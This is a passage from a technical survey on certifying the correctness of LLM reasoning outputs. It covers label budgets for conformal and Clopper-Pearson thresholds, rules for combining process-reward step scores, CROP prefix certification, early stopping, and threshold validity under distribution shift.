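With α and δ both at 10%, the minimum is 22 error-free accepted traces for one cutoff and 51 for 20 cutoffs. Lowering α to 5% raises these to 45 and 104. Halving the target roughly doubles the minimum, so very low targets need large labelled sets. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) tests 23 answering rules together, with δ = 5%. Certifying a 1% target with that many rules requires at least 611 error-free answers.

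Each error in the accepted set raises the requirement. The following table uses δ = 10%:

| Errors among accepted traces | 10% target, one cutoff | 10% target, 20 cutoffs | 5% target, one cutoff | 5% target, 20 cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 51 | 45 | 104 |
| 1 | 38 | 72 | 77 | 146 |
| 5 | 91 | 137 | 184 | 279 |
| 10 | 152 | 209 | 306 | 423 |

*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) tabulates the same relation in the other direction, giving the upper limit on the error rate for a given number of accepted cases. With δ = 10% and five errors, the limit is 9.1% for 100 accepted cases, 4.6% for 200 and 1.8% for 500.

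All these figures count only accepted traces. An operator who expects to accept 40% of traces must label about 260 to get 104 accepted ones. Even that is rarely enough, because in band A of the running example, where 2% of traces are wrong, 104 traces have only a 12% chance of containing no error.

With δ = 10% and 20 cutoffs, the chance of certifying band A for a 5% target rises to 51% with about 700 labels and to 77% with about 1,060. If the operator had fixed band A's cutoff in advance and tested no other, 460 labels would have given an 83% chance.

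*Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) reports that about 200 calibration documents were not enough to certify anything for a 5% risk target at 90% confidence. Certified coverage was 3% for a 10% target, 12% for 15% and 29% for 20%.

### When a procedure needs known errors

Conformal selection needs labelled *errors*, because it judges a new trace by how many known wrong traces score at least as high. In the version that compares new traces only with the *k* known errors, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(*k* + 1). To accept *R* traces from a batch of *m*, the Benjamini-Hochberg step needs a p-value of at most α*R*/*m*. The method therefore accepts either nothing or at least

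*R* ≥ *m*/(α(*k* + 1))

traces. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, gives the example of 199 known errors, a batch of 2,000 and a 10% target, for which the minimum is 100. With only 25 known errors, the method would have to accept at least 38.5% of the batch.

A more accurate model can be harder to certify because the same number of labels contains fewer errors. The effect is stronger if the operator sets the target as a fraction of the model's base error rate, because a lower error rate then also tightens the target. In Balaji's tests, Qwen3-8B answered 91% of problems correctly, and its calibration sets held six or seven errors on average. The minimum was 79 traces, more than the 55 in a batch, so the method could never accept anything. Qwen3.5-0.8B answered only a third of the problems correctly. Its calibration sets held about 108 errors, and conformal selection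 accepted some traces in 79% to 99% of trials, depending on the verifier signal.

*Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) uses a p-value whose denominator counts all calibration labels, which eases the difficulty. Choi explains that this is the same as running the errors-only version at a looser level, α(*n* + 1)/(*k* + 1), where *n* is the number of labels. The minimum then falls to *m*/(α(*n* + 1)), which in the running example is 17 traces instead of 99 for a batch of 1,000 and a 6% target. But the operator has to assume that errors are no more common among new traces than in the calibration set.

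Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, used the all-labels version and found the more accurate of two models *easier* to certify at a fixed target. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the method accepted up to half of LLaMA-2-13B-chat's correct answers with a 5% target, but almost none of OPT-13B's. LLaMA was wrong about a quarter of the time and OPT about half. (An answer counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, which is a fairly lenient test.)

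Gui and colleagues conclude that a few hundred labels are enough. In one setting, they had 500 labelled answers and kept 150 for calibration. With that many, the minimum for their batch of 500 and a 5% target is 67 accepted answers. With the errors-only denominator, the minimum would have been about 260 for LLaMA. The choice of denominator probably explains much of the difference from Balaji's results.

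Adding randomness to the p-values might also help with small calibration sets, because it fills in the gaps between the possible values. *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* (2026) does not establish how many more cases would be accepted as a result.

### How often certificates appear with 67 to 158 problems

Balaji tested seven open models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, five verifier signals and about 37,000 graded traces. The certification tests used school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Balaji used calibration sets of only 67 to 158 problems to imitate tasks where an expert has to grade each answer, although a program can grade GSM8K answers almost for free. Each test was repeated 1,000 times with different splits of the problems.

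The main comparison paired each of the seven models with three of the signals, giving 21 pairs. One signal summarised the probabilities of the words in the trace. Another decoded the model's internal activations into words and tracked how they changed from step to step. The third was a linear probe on the activations.

With the target set at three quarters of the base error rate (12% for a model that is wrong 16% of the time), the Clopper-Pearson procedure with 20 cutoffs returned a cutoff in at most 10% of draws for 15 of the 21 pairs. Mean coverage reached 10% for only two pairs. With a fixed 5% target, mean coverage was 0.1% or less for every signal, as the formula predicts. That target requires at least 104 error-free traces, and four of the seven calibration sets had fewer than 104 traces in total.

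Mean coverage can mislead here because the outcome is close to all or nothing. The probe on Qwen3-4B had a mean coverage of 8%, but it accepted about two thirds of the traces in 11% of calibration draws and none in the rest. An operator with one calibration set would probably have had no traces accepted.

The verifier's quality mattered more than the model's. When the target equalled the base error rate, coverage rose with the verifier's AUC across the seven models (rank correlation 0.79), while its relation to model accuracy was weak and could have been due to chance. On Qwen3.5-4B, with the target at three quarters of the base rate, the probe (AUC 0.82) fired in 62% of draws and the word-probability signal (AUC 0.73) in 22%. Seven small models on one benchmark are too few to settle the point, but an operator may gain more by improving the verifier than by switching models.

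### Why rare certificates are less trustworthy

The guarantee from the previous section counts a calibration set that produces no threshold as a success, but the operator only acts on certificates that exist. Since a procedure can fail only when it fires, Balaji divides the allowance δ by the firing probability:

P(true error above target | certificate) ≤ δ/P(fire)

With δ = 10%, a procedure that issues a certificate in every draw will be wrong in at most 10% of draws. If a procedure issues one in only 20% of draws, up to half of its certificates could be wrong. If it issues one in 10% of draws or fewer, all of them could be wrong.

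An extreme case shows that the formula can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose a procedure ignores the labels, accepts every trace in a random 10% of draws and abstains in the rest. If the model's base error rate is above the target, every certificate is wrong, but the procedure still satisfies its guarantee because it issues certificates in only 10% of draws.

Real procedures do look at the labels, so Balaji simulated them. The simulation drew scores for correct and wrong traces from two overlapping bell curves, which made the true error above any threshold known exactly. It ran 20,000 calibration sets in each of eight settings. Five of them were:

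| Base error | AUC | Calibration problems | Target | Fired | Wrong, share of all draws | Wrong, share of certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.82 | 154 | 12% | 55.8% | 0.14% | 0.3% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 12% | 11.2% | 0.18% | 1.6% |
| 9% | 0.66 | 153 | 6.8% | 1.9% | 0.27% | 14.8% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 8% | 0.5% | 0.26% | 52.0% |
| 22% | 0.76 | 78 | 11% | 0.4% | 0.25% | 69.4% |

The failure rate over all draws never exceeded 0.3%, but more than two thirds of the certificates in the last row were wrong. When the verifier is weak and the target strict, the procedure fires mainly on calibration sets that happen to contain unusually few high-scoring errors, and those sets mislead the operator. A low firing probability doesn't always mean bad certificates, as the second row shows. The formula allowed up to 89% of the certificates there to be wrong, but only 1.6% were.

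Most wrong certificates missed the target by a small margin. In seven of the eight settings, their median true error rate was 4% to 12% above the target in relative terms, which for a target of 8% means a true error rate of 8.3% to 9.0%. The worst tenth exceeded the target by at least 13% to 28%, depending on the setting. In the eighth setting, the procedure issued only two certificates in 20,000 draws, and both were wrong, with true error rates 54% and 63% above the target.

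For many uses, 9% instead of 8% would be tolerable. The stated confidence is still misleading, because an operator with a certificate from the last row of the table would believe it was at least 90% likely to be sound.

### Starting where a certificate is possible

To make the procedure return a cutoff more often, Balaji uses the fixed-sequence test from the previous section, with cutoffs taken from the training data. The test skips the cutoffs that accept fewer traces than the minimum and starts at the first one that is expected to accept at least *c* times the minimum.

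The multiplier *c* matters because if the sequence starts at the minimum itself, the first test allows no errors. When the target equalled the base error rate, *c* = 1 gave a mean coverage of 13%, compared with 21% for the procedure with 20 cutoffs. If *c* is 3 and both α and δ are 10%, the sequence starts at about 66 accepted traces and the first test allows three errors. Balaji chose *c* between 1 and 4 by simulating calibration sets with the AUC and base error rate estimated from the training problems. This choice uses no calibration data, so the proof still holds.

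At three quarters of the base error rate, mean coverage rose from 0.05 to 0.16, and the average firing probability rose from 10% to 28%. Only four pairs fired in 10% of draws or fewer, down from 15. Most of the gain needed both parts of the remedy. Cutting the original procedure from 20 cutoffs to five raised mean coverage only to 0.07. Testing just the starting cutoff gave mean coverage of 0.10, and continuing to looser cutoffs added the remaining 0.06.

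In simulations, the remedy used more of the error allowance, exceeding the target in up to 5.5% of all draws, within the permitted 10%. In the settings where it issued a certificate at least 40% of the time, 6% to 11% of its certificates were wrong. It therefore avoids the worst cases in the table above, but it doesn't separately limit the share of issued certificates that are wrong.

Other studies also leave cutoffs that have no chance of passing out of the sequence, or choose a cutoff beforehand. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) drops any cutoff that accepts fewer calibration examples than 25 or the minimum, whichever is larger. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) covers a system that translates answers into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Selectors calibrated first on development data and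 then on calibration data produced certificates in 12 of 20 partitions of the data, while another selector, COVCAL, produced none. Because the selectors differ, the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing the threshold early.

### What a larger budget buys

A mean coverage of 0.16 is still low, and changing the starting point does not remove the minimum. Balaji therefore simulated larger calibration sets for a model with a base error rate of 16% and a target of 12%. With a verifier AUC of 0.76, the remedy certified some traces in most draws once the set had about 200 problems, and covered half the traces at about 500. With an AUC of 0.66, it certified fewer than half the traces even with 3,000 problems. The remedy improved most on the original procedure when the set had fewer than a few hundred problems.

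These curves assume bell-shaped scores and a target close to the base error rate. An operator who wants to cut errors from 16% to 5% will need many more labels, or the verifier may be unable to reach that target at a useful coverage however many labels they collect.

Comparing candidate models before calibration also uses labels. To find the most accurate model on a fixed set, an operator can skip every question on which all the candidates agree, because its label changes all their scores equally. In *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026), labelling only the disagreements settled the choice by accuracy in all 108 comparisons, but it never settled which model had the lowest accepted-and-wrong rate averaged over coverage. Two models may give the same answer but rank it differently for acceptance, so the operator still needs to know whether it is right. Labelling 20% of the cases could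 not have identified the winner by this rate with certainty in 96 of the 108 comparisons.

### Planning before labelling starts

An operator can do most of this planning with the problems already labelled for training the verifier, or with a small pilot set. For a right-or-wrong label and a target for selective error, the steps are:

1. **Check that the target is possible.** Set α and δ, estimate the base error rate *b*, and calculate the minimum abstention, (*b* − α)/(1 − α). Kotte recommends this check before running any certification procedure.
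2. **Calculate the minimum number of labels.** Choose the number of cutoffs, find the minimum accepted set from the formula and divide it by the coverage you expect. If the result exceeds the budget, the plan has already failed. If it doesn't, the plan may still fail, because the formula assumes no errors.
3. **Simulate the calibration.** For several sizes *n*, generate a few thousand artificial calibration sets. Make each trace wrong with probability *b*. Draw its score from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for a wrong trace and on μ for a correct one. Set μ to √2 times the standard normal quantile of the verifier's AUC, which is about 1.0 for an AUC of 0.76. Take the AUC from problems the verifier was not trained on. Run the planned procedure on every set, and record how often it fires and how much it accepts.
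4. **Choose *n* with a margin.** A firing probability of 90% with δ = 10% limits wrong certificates to 11% of those issued. Balaji's forecasts of this kind were off by 10 percentage points on average, when the mean firing probability was 28%, though they ranked the 21 pairs fairly well. Repeat the simulation with a slightly lower AUC and a different base error rate, especially if the pilot contained only a handful of wrong traces.
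5. **Change the plan if *n* is too large.** Use fewer cutoffs, improve the verifier or accept a looser target. If none of these is acceptable, spend the money on reviewing outputs instead of on labels that will probably produce no certificate.
6. **Decide what happens if the procedure doesn't fire.** An operator who keeps adding labels and testing again until a certificate appears can exceed δ, because each test is another chance to pass by luck. If the plan allows for two tests, run each at δ/2 and use that figure in the simulation. Record the simulated firing probability and report it with any certificate.

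## Using step scores to judge a trace, keep part of it or stop early

The thresholds described so far apply to one score per trace, but a process reward model scores each step. An operator can combine the step scores into a trace score and set thresholds on it as before. The operator can also use the step scores to keep the sound opening steps of a flawed trace, or to stop the model partway through a trace that isn't worth finishing.

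### Combining step scores into one

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, score a trace by its lowest, average or last step score. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, multiply the step scores. *Grounding the Score* (2026) uses the geometric mean, which is the *T*-th root of that product for a trace of *T* steps.

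The table applies all five rules to three invented traces. The first has five steps, scored 0.98, 0.95, 0.40, 0.97 and 0.96. In the other two, every step scores 0.98.

| Rule | Five steps, one at 0.40 | 20 steps at 0.98 | 40 steps at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Product | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Geometric mean | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Last step | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

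The product falls as a trace gets longer, even if every step looks equally good. With a cutoff of 0.5, the operator would reject any trace of 35 or more steps that each score 0.98. At 60 steps the product is 0.30, lower than for the short trace with an obviously doubtful step. *StrictPRMBench* (2026), an audit of ways to combine step scores, treats this length bias as established. The bias may sometimes happen to improve the ranking, because wrong traces tend to be longer. But hard problems also need longer solutions, so the operator would withhold many sound answers to them.

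The mean has the opposite weakness, because one low score barely changes it in a long trace. If 39 steps score 0.98 and one scores 0.10, the mean is still 0.96, although the trace almost certainly contains an error.

The right rule also depends on whether a step score estimates that the step is correct or that the trace will still reach a correct answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) recommends using the product or the minimum if the scores estimate step correctness, and the last step's score if they estimate whether the trace will succeed. For example, if a trace has an 80% chance of reaching a correct answer after each of its ten steps, its final chance is still 80%. Multiplying the ten scores would wrongly give 11%. In the paper's tests, the last score worked best for verifiers trained on repeated continuations, while the product and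 the minimum worked better for verifiers trained on labels from people or judge models.

In other comparisons, no way of combining step scores was clearly best. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the mean did slightly better than the minimum on mathematics problems, but kept the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof. On questions about tables, *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data* (2025) gave the final steps more weight than a plain average does, and results improved by 1.1 to 4.6 percentage points on four data sets.

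Most of these tests measured how well a rule picks the best of several solutions to the same problem. An accept threshold is applied across different problems, where trace lengths vary much more, so a rule that does well in these tests may be a poor basis for a threshold.

### Why the combined score needs its own calibration

Even perfectly calibrated step scores don't determine the chance that a whole trace is free of errors. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of being correct, the share of error-free traces can be anywhere from 60%, when no trace has more than one error, to 98%, when the same 2% of traces are wrong at every step. For 40 steps, the range is 20% to 98%.

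The product of the step scores gives the right answer when errors are independent, but steps in a trace usually depend on each other. Suppose a model uses the same formula in five consecutive steps, and a verifier gives the formula an 80% chance of being correct and finds no other possible source of error. It scores each step 0.8, and the product is 0.33. But the five steps are either all right or all wrong, so the chance that all are correct is 0.8.

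Multiplying the scores would be valid if each one gave the chance that a step is correct *given that all earlier steps are correct*. The five scores would then be 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Labels that stop at the first error encourage a verifier to produce scores of this kind, because it trains only on steps that follow correct ones. The scores would still have to be very accurate. If the true chance at each step is 0.99 and the verifier reports 0.98, the product after 40 steps is 0.45 when it should be 0.67.

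The operator should therefore treat any combined score as uncalibrated, and either fit a calibration map to trace-level labels or set the cutoff by counting errors. If users care only about the answer, a score calibrated on labels for "no errors anywhere" will understate the chance that the answer is correct.

A single map from the product of step scores to a probability may not be enough. If a sound 40-step trace and a five-step trace with one doubtful step both have a product of 0.45, the map must assign them the same probability. A calibrator that also uses trace length can assign them different ones.

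### A calibrator for whole agent runs

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) extends this idea with Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), a method for agents that use tools over many steps. HTC starts with 48 numbers that summarise the probabilities the agent's language model assigned to its own words, and it needs no process reward model. The numbers describe how confidence changes from step to step, how unstable it is within a step, how it looks at the beginning and end of the run, and how long the run is.

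A logistic regression, fitted to runs labelled as successes or failures, then turns the 48 numbers into a probability of success. This is Platt scaling with 48 inputs instead of one. Runs are expensive to collect and label, so one version reduces the risk of fitting noise by adding a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.

The table compares this version with the model's average word confidence in the last step, after temperature scaling. SimpleQA has short factual questions, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and HLE is Humanity's Last Exam.

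| Benchmark | Score | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Last step | 0.071 | 0.178 | 0.698 |
| SimpleQA | HTC | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | Last step | 0.139 | 0.258 | 0.610 |
| GPQA | HTC | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 |
| HLE | Last step | 0.436 | 0.278 | 0.628 |
| HLE | HTC | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |

On SimpleQA and GPQA, HTC ranked successful runs above failed ones more reliably, so an operator could accept more runs at the same error rate. On HLE, the calibration error fell sharply, but the ranking barely improved. Temperature scaling can't move a score across 0.5, so it is a weak baseline on a benchmark where agents nearly always fail. If agents succeeded on 10% of the questions, predicting 0.10 every time would also give a Brier score of 0.090. Platt scaling of the last-step score would have been a fairer comparison.

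HTC also did better than larger neural networks with only 100 to 400 labelled runs from SimpleQA. The labels came from a judge model that agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time. An operator setting a 5% error target would need more accurate labels.

### Finding the first error

An operator can use a trace score to detect that something is wrong, but not to find where. The simplest way to locate the problem is to set a cutoff for step scores and report the first step that falls below it. If no step does, the detector reports no error. Like the minimum rule, this method flags a trace based only on its lowest step score, but it also reports a location.

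The cutoff also affects where the detector locates the error. Raising it catches more errors, but the detector may then stop at a sound step before the real error.

Accuracy is a poor guide to choosing the cutoff because most steps are correct. Ye and colleagues had a judge model check 1,152 steps of mathematics solutions, of which 11.2% contained errors. The judge was right on 78.6% of the steps. A judge that passed every step would have been right on 88.8% of them without finding any errors.

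Researchers therefore often use the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors that the detector catches:

F1 = 2 × errors caught/(number of flags + number of errors)

An operator might then pick the cutoff with the highest F1. To see the problem with this, suppose the bands in the running example come from each trace's lowest step score, and consider only whether the detector flags the right traces:

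| Bands flagged | Traces flagged | Wrong traces caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 100 | 70 | 0.52 |
| C, D | 300 | 130 | 0.56 |
| B, C, D | 600 | 160 | 0.42 |
| All | 1,000 | 168 | 0.29 |

F1 is highest when the operator flags bands C and D and accepts the rest, whatever an error costs. If withholding a correct answer costs $5 and there are no reviewers, this cutoff is cheapest only when a wrong answer costs between about $12 and $45. If a wrong answer costs $100, the operator should accept only band A, and using the F1 cutoff would cost an extra $1,650 per thousand traces. If a wrong answer costs $5, the operator should accept bands A to C, and the F1 cutoff would cost an extra $400 per thousand traces.

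F1 is a reasonable way to compare detectors on a benchmark, but for deployment the operator needs a cutoff based on costs or an error target.

### Keeping the sound opening of a trace

The early steps of a trace can still be usable when a later step is wrong. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CROP (Conformal Reasoning Output Prefixes), which keeps an opening run of steps and limits how often that run contains an error. The operator can send the remaining steps to a reviewer or have a model rewrite them.

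CROP works as follows:

1. Take labelled traces that played no part in training the verifier. The label needed for each is the position of its first wrong step, or a note that it has none.
2. Give every step a risk score, with higher scores for steps more likely to be wrong. One minus a process reward model's score will do.
3. For each candidate threshold, keep the steps of a trace from the beginning until one exceeds the threshold. Discard that step and everything after it.
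4. Count a failure if the kept part contains a labelled error.
5. Add 1 to the number of failures and divide by the number of traces plus 1.
6. Choose the largest threshold for which the result is at most the target α.

If no threshold qualifies, CROP keeps nothing. Here are five invented traces with three candidate thresholds:

| Trace | Risk score of each step | First wrong step | Kept at 0.2 | Kept at 0.6 | Kept at 0.8 |
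|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.10 | None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.05, 0.30, 0.70 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 (failure) |
| 3 | 0.10, 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 | None | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.10, 0.35, 0.20 | 2 | 1 | 3 (failure) | 3 (failure) |
| 5 | 0.60, 0.10, 0.90 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Failures | | | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (Failures + 1)/6 | | | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% |

For a target of 35%, CROP sets the threshold at 0.6 and keeps 15 of the 17 steps. At 0.2 it would keep only seven. Trace 5 loses all its steps at that threshold because its first step, although correct, has a high risk score.

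Five traces are too few to certify a 5% target, because the corrected rate is 1/6 even if none of them fail. The lowest possible rate with *n* traces is 1/(*n* + 1), so a 5% target needs at least 19 traces. The target allows no failures with exactly 19 traces and up to 14 with 300.

The rule is conformal risk control with "the kept part contains an error" as the loss. Raising the threshold only adds steps, so this loss can never fall. The guarantee requires whole traces to be exchangeable, but the steps within a trace can depend on each other in any way, which avoids the difficulty with multiplying step scores. The scores don't have to be probabilities, although poor scores will make CROP keep very little.

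### An average over all traces

CROP's guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and all future traces. Returning nothing counts as a success, as in conformal selection. If CROP returned nothing for 80% of traces, a 5% bound would therefore allow errors in a quarter of the openings it did return.

The difference was small in the main tests. CROP returned nothing for 6.4% of traces on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, and always returned something on Arithmetic, a set of calculations with nested brackets. The measured failure rate on GSM8K was 5.1% of all traces, which means that about 5.4% of the openings CROP returned contained a labelled error.

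The failure rate also varies around the average with trace length and problem complexity. With the two sets combined, it was 2.8% for traces of two to five steps and 9.7% for those of ten or more. On Arithmetic, it rose from about 2% on the simplest problems to 7.3% on the most complex. An operator who wants a 5% bound for long traces has to define that group in advance and calibrate it separately.

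The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the labels, which came from judge models for GSM8K and from programs and a judge model for Arithmetic. If the labels put the first error too late, CROP may keep a false step and count it as sound. Even human experts often disagree on which step contains the first error.

### How much of a trace CROP keeps

Cheung and colleagues compared CROP with a method that keeps either the whole trace or nothing. Both used the same step scores and a 5% target. The figures are averages over 20 random splits of the data. The last column gives the average distance between the point where a method stopped and the end of the sound part, as a share of the trace.

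| Data set | Method | Kept part contains an error | Steps kept | Distance from the right stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | All or nothing | 4.4% | 95.8% | 4.5% |
| Arithmetic | CROP | 4.3% | 97.2% | 2.3% |
| GSM8K | All or nothing | 5.1% | 77.9% | 15.9% |
| GSM8K | CROP | 5.1% | 81.6% | 11.7% |

The Arithmetic figures are high partly because the task was easy. Only about 8% of the traces contained an error, so keeping every step would have come close to the target. With random risk scores, CROP still kept 62% of the steps on Arithmetic, but only 27% on GSM8K.

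On GSM8K, the 95% intervals for steps kept overlap (81.6 ± 4.3 and 77.9 ± 2.0), but comparing the methods within each split shows a gain of 3.7 percentage points (interval 0.6 to 6.9). Because the splits reuse the same traces, these intervals measure variation between splits, not how much the result would vary with new data. At a stricter target of 2.5%, CROP kept slightly less than the all-or-nothing method on GSM8K, though the difference was within the noise.

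CROP keeps more steps than the all-or-nothing method but fewer complete traces. In a test that pooled the two data sets and used a process reward model's scores, CROP kept 89.8% of steps and 83.7% of traces in full, compared with 85.6% and 86.5% for the all-or-nothing method. An operator who can use only finished answers would therefore do better with the all-or-nothing method.

### Why a better AUC can mean shorter openings

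The AUC for steps measures how often a wrong step has a higher risk score than a correct one. Cheung and colleagues prove that two verifiers with the same AUC can keep very different amounts of a trace. Suppose a trace has two correct steps followed by a wrong one. One verifier gives the steps risk scores of 0.7, 0 and 0.8, and the other gives them 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Both rank the wrong step highest, so both have a perfect AUC of 1. At a threshold of 0.5, CROP keeps nothing with the first verifier and both correct steps with the second.

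One false alarm early in a trace discards everything after it, but the AUC treats a false alarm the same wherever it occurs. On GSM8K, adding other features to the process reward model's score raised the step AUC from 0.866 to 0.881, but the share of steps kept at a 5% target fell from 82% to 63%. A higher AUC usually went with longer openings, but an operator choosing between verifiers for CROP should compare how much they keep at the target.

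Step-labelled data can make errors misleadingly easy to detect. On PRM800K, a large set of human-labelled mathematics solutions, a simple model using only surface features such as text length, punctuation and step position had an AUC of 0.992, compared with 0.933 for the process reward model. Ye and colleagues point out that such labelled traces end at the first error. The wrong step is therefore always last, so the simple model could probably identify it by position. On ProcessBench, whose traces continue past the first error, similar features had an AUC of only 0.706. A deployed model keeps writing after a mistake, so the operator should calibrate on complete traces.

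### Using the kept steps to repair an answer

Cheung and colleagues also gave the kept steps to four small open models and asked them to finish the problem. They compared this with giving the models only the question, the full original trace, or whatever the all-or-nothing method had kept. The opening steps kept by CROP beat the best alternative in five of eight combinations of model and data set, by up to 5.5 percentage points, and were about one point worse in the other three.

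The results depended on whether CROP had stopped in time. Among traces that originally had a wrong answer, an opening that ended exactly at the first error raised accuracy by 5.9 points over the question alone and by 20.3 points over the full trace. If the opening included an error, accuracy was 20.1 points lower than with the question alone.

Llama 3.1 did worse with CROP than with the best alternative on both data sets. A model from the same family had generated the original traces, and Llama tended to repeat the mistakes in those traces. On Arithmetic, it repeated the original wrong answer 12.8% of the time when given the question alone and 31.8% of the time when given the CROP opening, even though CROP often removed that answer. An operator might get better repairs from a model in a different family.

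A limit on answer length may have exaggerated the benefit of keeping the opening of a trace. In the paper's four examples of successful repairs, the model that received only the question ran out of space before finishing. A model that also receives the opening has less left to write, which helps under a tight limit and might matter less without one.

CROP's bound doesn't cover the repaired answer, which is a new output. The operator needs a separate score and threshold to decide whether to accept it.

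### Stopping a trace that will probably fail

CROP works on finished traces, so it saves no computation on the original attempt. Davidov and colleagues' method can stop the model while it is still writing. A small neural network reads the model's internal activations after every token and estimates the chance that the final answer will be correct. If the estimate falls below a threshold *r*, the model stops and the system abstains.

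The threshold equals the value of abstaining, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer is worth 0. If handing the problem to a person is worth 0.3, stopping is worth more than continuing with a 20% chance of success. The network needs only trace-level labels.

With a perfect estimate of the chance of success, Davidov and colleagues prove that this rule is never worse on average than letting every trace finish, or than deciding before the model starts. It isn't always better than deciding at a fixed later point. Suppose the chance of success is 20% after 50 tokens, but by token 100 it will have either risen to 80% (with probability 1/4) or dropped to zero. Stopping at once is worth 0.3. Waiting until token 100 and then deciding is worth 1/4 × 0.8 + 3/4 × 0.3, or 0.425. The rule gives up the chance of a recovery, which costs nothing only if traces that look bad rarely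 recover. (The calculation ignores the cost of the extra tokens.)

These proofs compare average rewards. They don't bound the share of accepted answers that are wrong or account for errors in a real estimate.

In tests on OlympiadBench, the rule worked better than deciding before the first token or after 100 tokens. When the system abstained on 90% of problems, 64% of Phi-3's remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the best alternative. For Qwen2.5 the figures were 91% and 75%. But the rule discarded most of Phi-3's correct answers. Out of every 1,000 problems, Phi-3 could answer about 160 correctly. At this setting it gave 100 answers, 64 of them correct, so about 96 correct answers were lost. The study didn't compare the rule with judging finished traces, so it doesn't show how much accuracy an operator loses by stopping early.

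On average, stopped traces ended in the first half of their expected length. The rule saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as deciding before the model wrote anything when the abstention rate was 10%, and 92% to 95% as many when it was 90%.

An operator can use the methods described earlier to add an error bound. A trace finishes only if its estimated chance of success never drops below the threshold, so its lowest estimate serves as its score. The operator runs the calibration traces to the end, records each one's lowest estimate and final label, and tests the candidate thresholds in a fixed order. The resulting certificate bounds the selective error of answers from traces that finish.

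### Stopping when the answer has settled

A model may also reach an answer early and use thousands more tokens rechecking it. In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) try to detect when further reasoning will no longer change the answer. Their system then stops the reasoning and gives the current answer instead of abstaining.

To train the detector, Wu and colleagues let a model reason up to its maximum length, then cut the trace at intermediate steps and forced an answer at each. They trained a linear probe to predict from the model's activations whether the forced answer would match the final one. In use, the system averages the probe's predictions over ten steps and stops the trace when the average reaches a threshold, so one brief spike doesn't end it.

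In one example, the model reached the correct answer at step 38 of 48, where the probe's estimated chance of agreement with the final answer was 0.72. The estimate dropped to 0.48 while the model rechecked its work, then rose to 0.985 when the model returned to the same answer at step 41.

Wu and colleagues set the threshold with Learn then Test, testing candidates in a fixed sequence from strictest to loosest. This guarantees that, with high probability over calibration sets, the expected rate of disagreement with the full-length answer stays within a chosen limit. That limit doesn't apply to how often the early answer is wrong. If full-length answers are wrong 30% of the time and early stopping changes at most 10% of answers, up to 40% of the early answers could be wrong.

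This guarantee is weaker, but calibrating it requires no answer key. The operator only has to compare the model's early answers with its own later ones. Wu and colleagues also tried a probe that predicts correctness, but it was overconfident. The model can't solve some problems however long it reasons, so even the strictest threshold can't guarantee a low error rate.

The tests used three open reasoning models with 32 to 70 billion parameters. On questions from the same source as the calibration data, early stopping saved up to 60% of the reasoning tokens with little loss of accuracy, though the test had only 50 questions. On three other benchmarks, a probe and threshold from the original source saved up to 20% of the tokens with one of the models, and did at least as well as cutting every trace at a fixed length.

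Some of the savings came from problems the model couldn't solve, where it had stopped making progress. The system still answers these problems, usually wrongly, so an operator who uses this kind of early stopping still needs a correctness score and an accept threshold. The calibration traces for that threshold should end where the deployed system would stop them, because a score calibrated on full-length traces may be miscalibrated on shorter ones.

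## Keeping thresholds valid after deployment

The bounds described so far hold only if future traces come from the same source as the calibration traces. Four ordinary changes break that assumption: users bring new tasks, the developer changes the model or the verifier, the mix of topics shifts, or the system starts choosing among several outputs using the same score it later uses to accept them. The operator cannot detect any of these changes from a certificate, because it was computed from the calibration traces.

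### New tasks

Selective error rises with the base error rate, even if the verifier works as well as before. Suppose the verifier in the running example still accepts 38 of every 168 wrong traces and 662 of every 832 correct ones, but new problems raise the base error rate from 16.8% to 30%. Selective error doubles from 5.4% to 10.9%, while coverage falls only from 70% to 62.5%, so an operator who monitors only coverage may miss the increase in errors.

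Verifiers often get worse on new tasks too. In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji applied verifier signals trained on GSM8K, and thresholds calibrated on it, to the same models' answers on other benchmarks covering school science, commonsense questions, yes-or-no questions that take several steps of inference, and logic puzzles. The target was each model's base error rate on GSM8K, which is lenient because accepting every GSM8K trace would roughly have met it.

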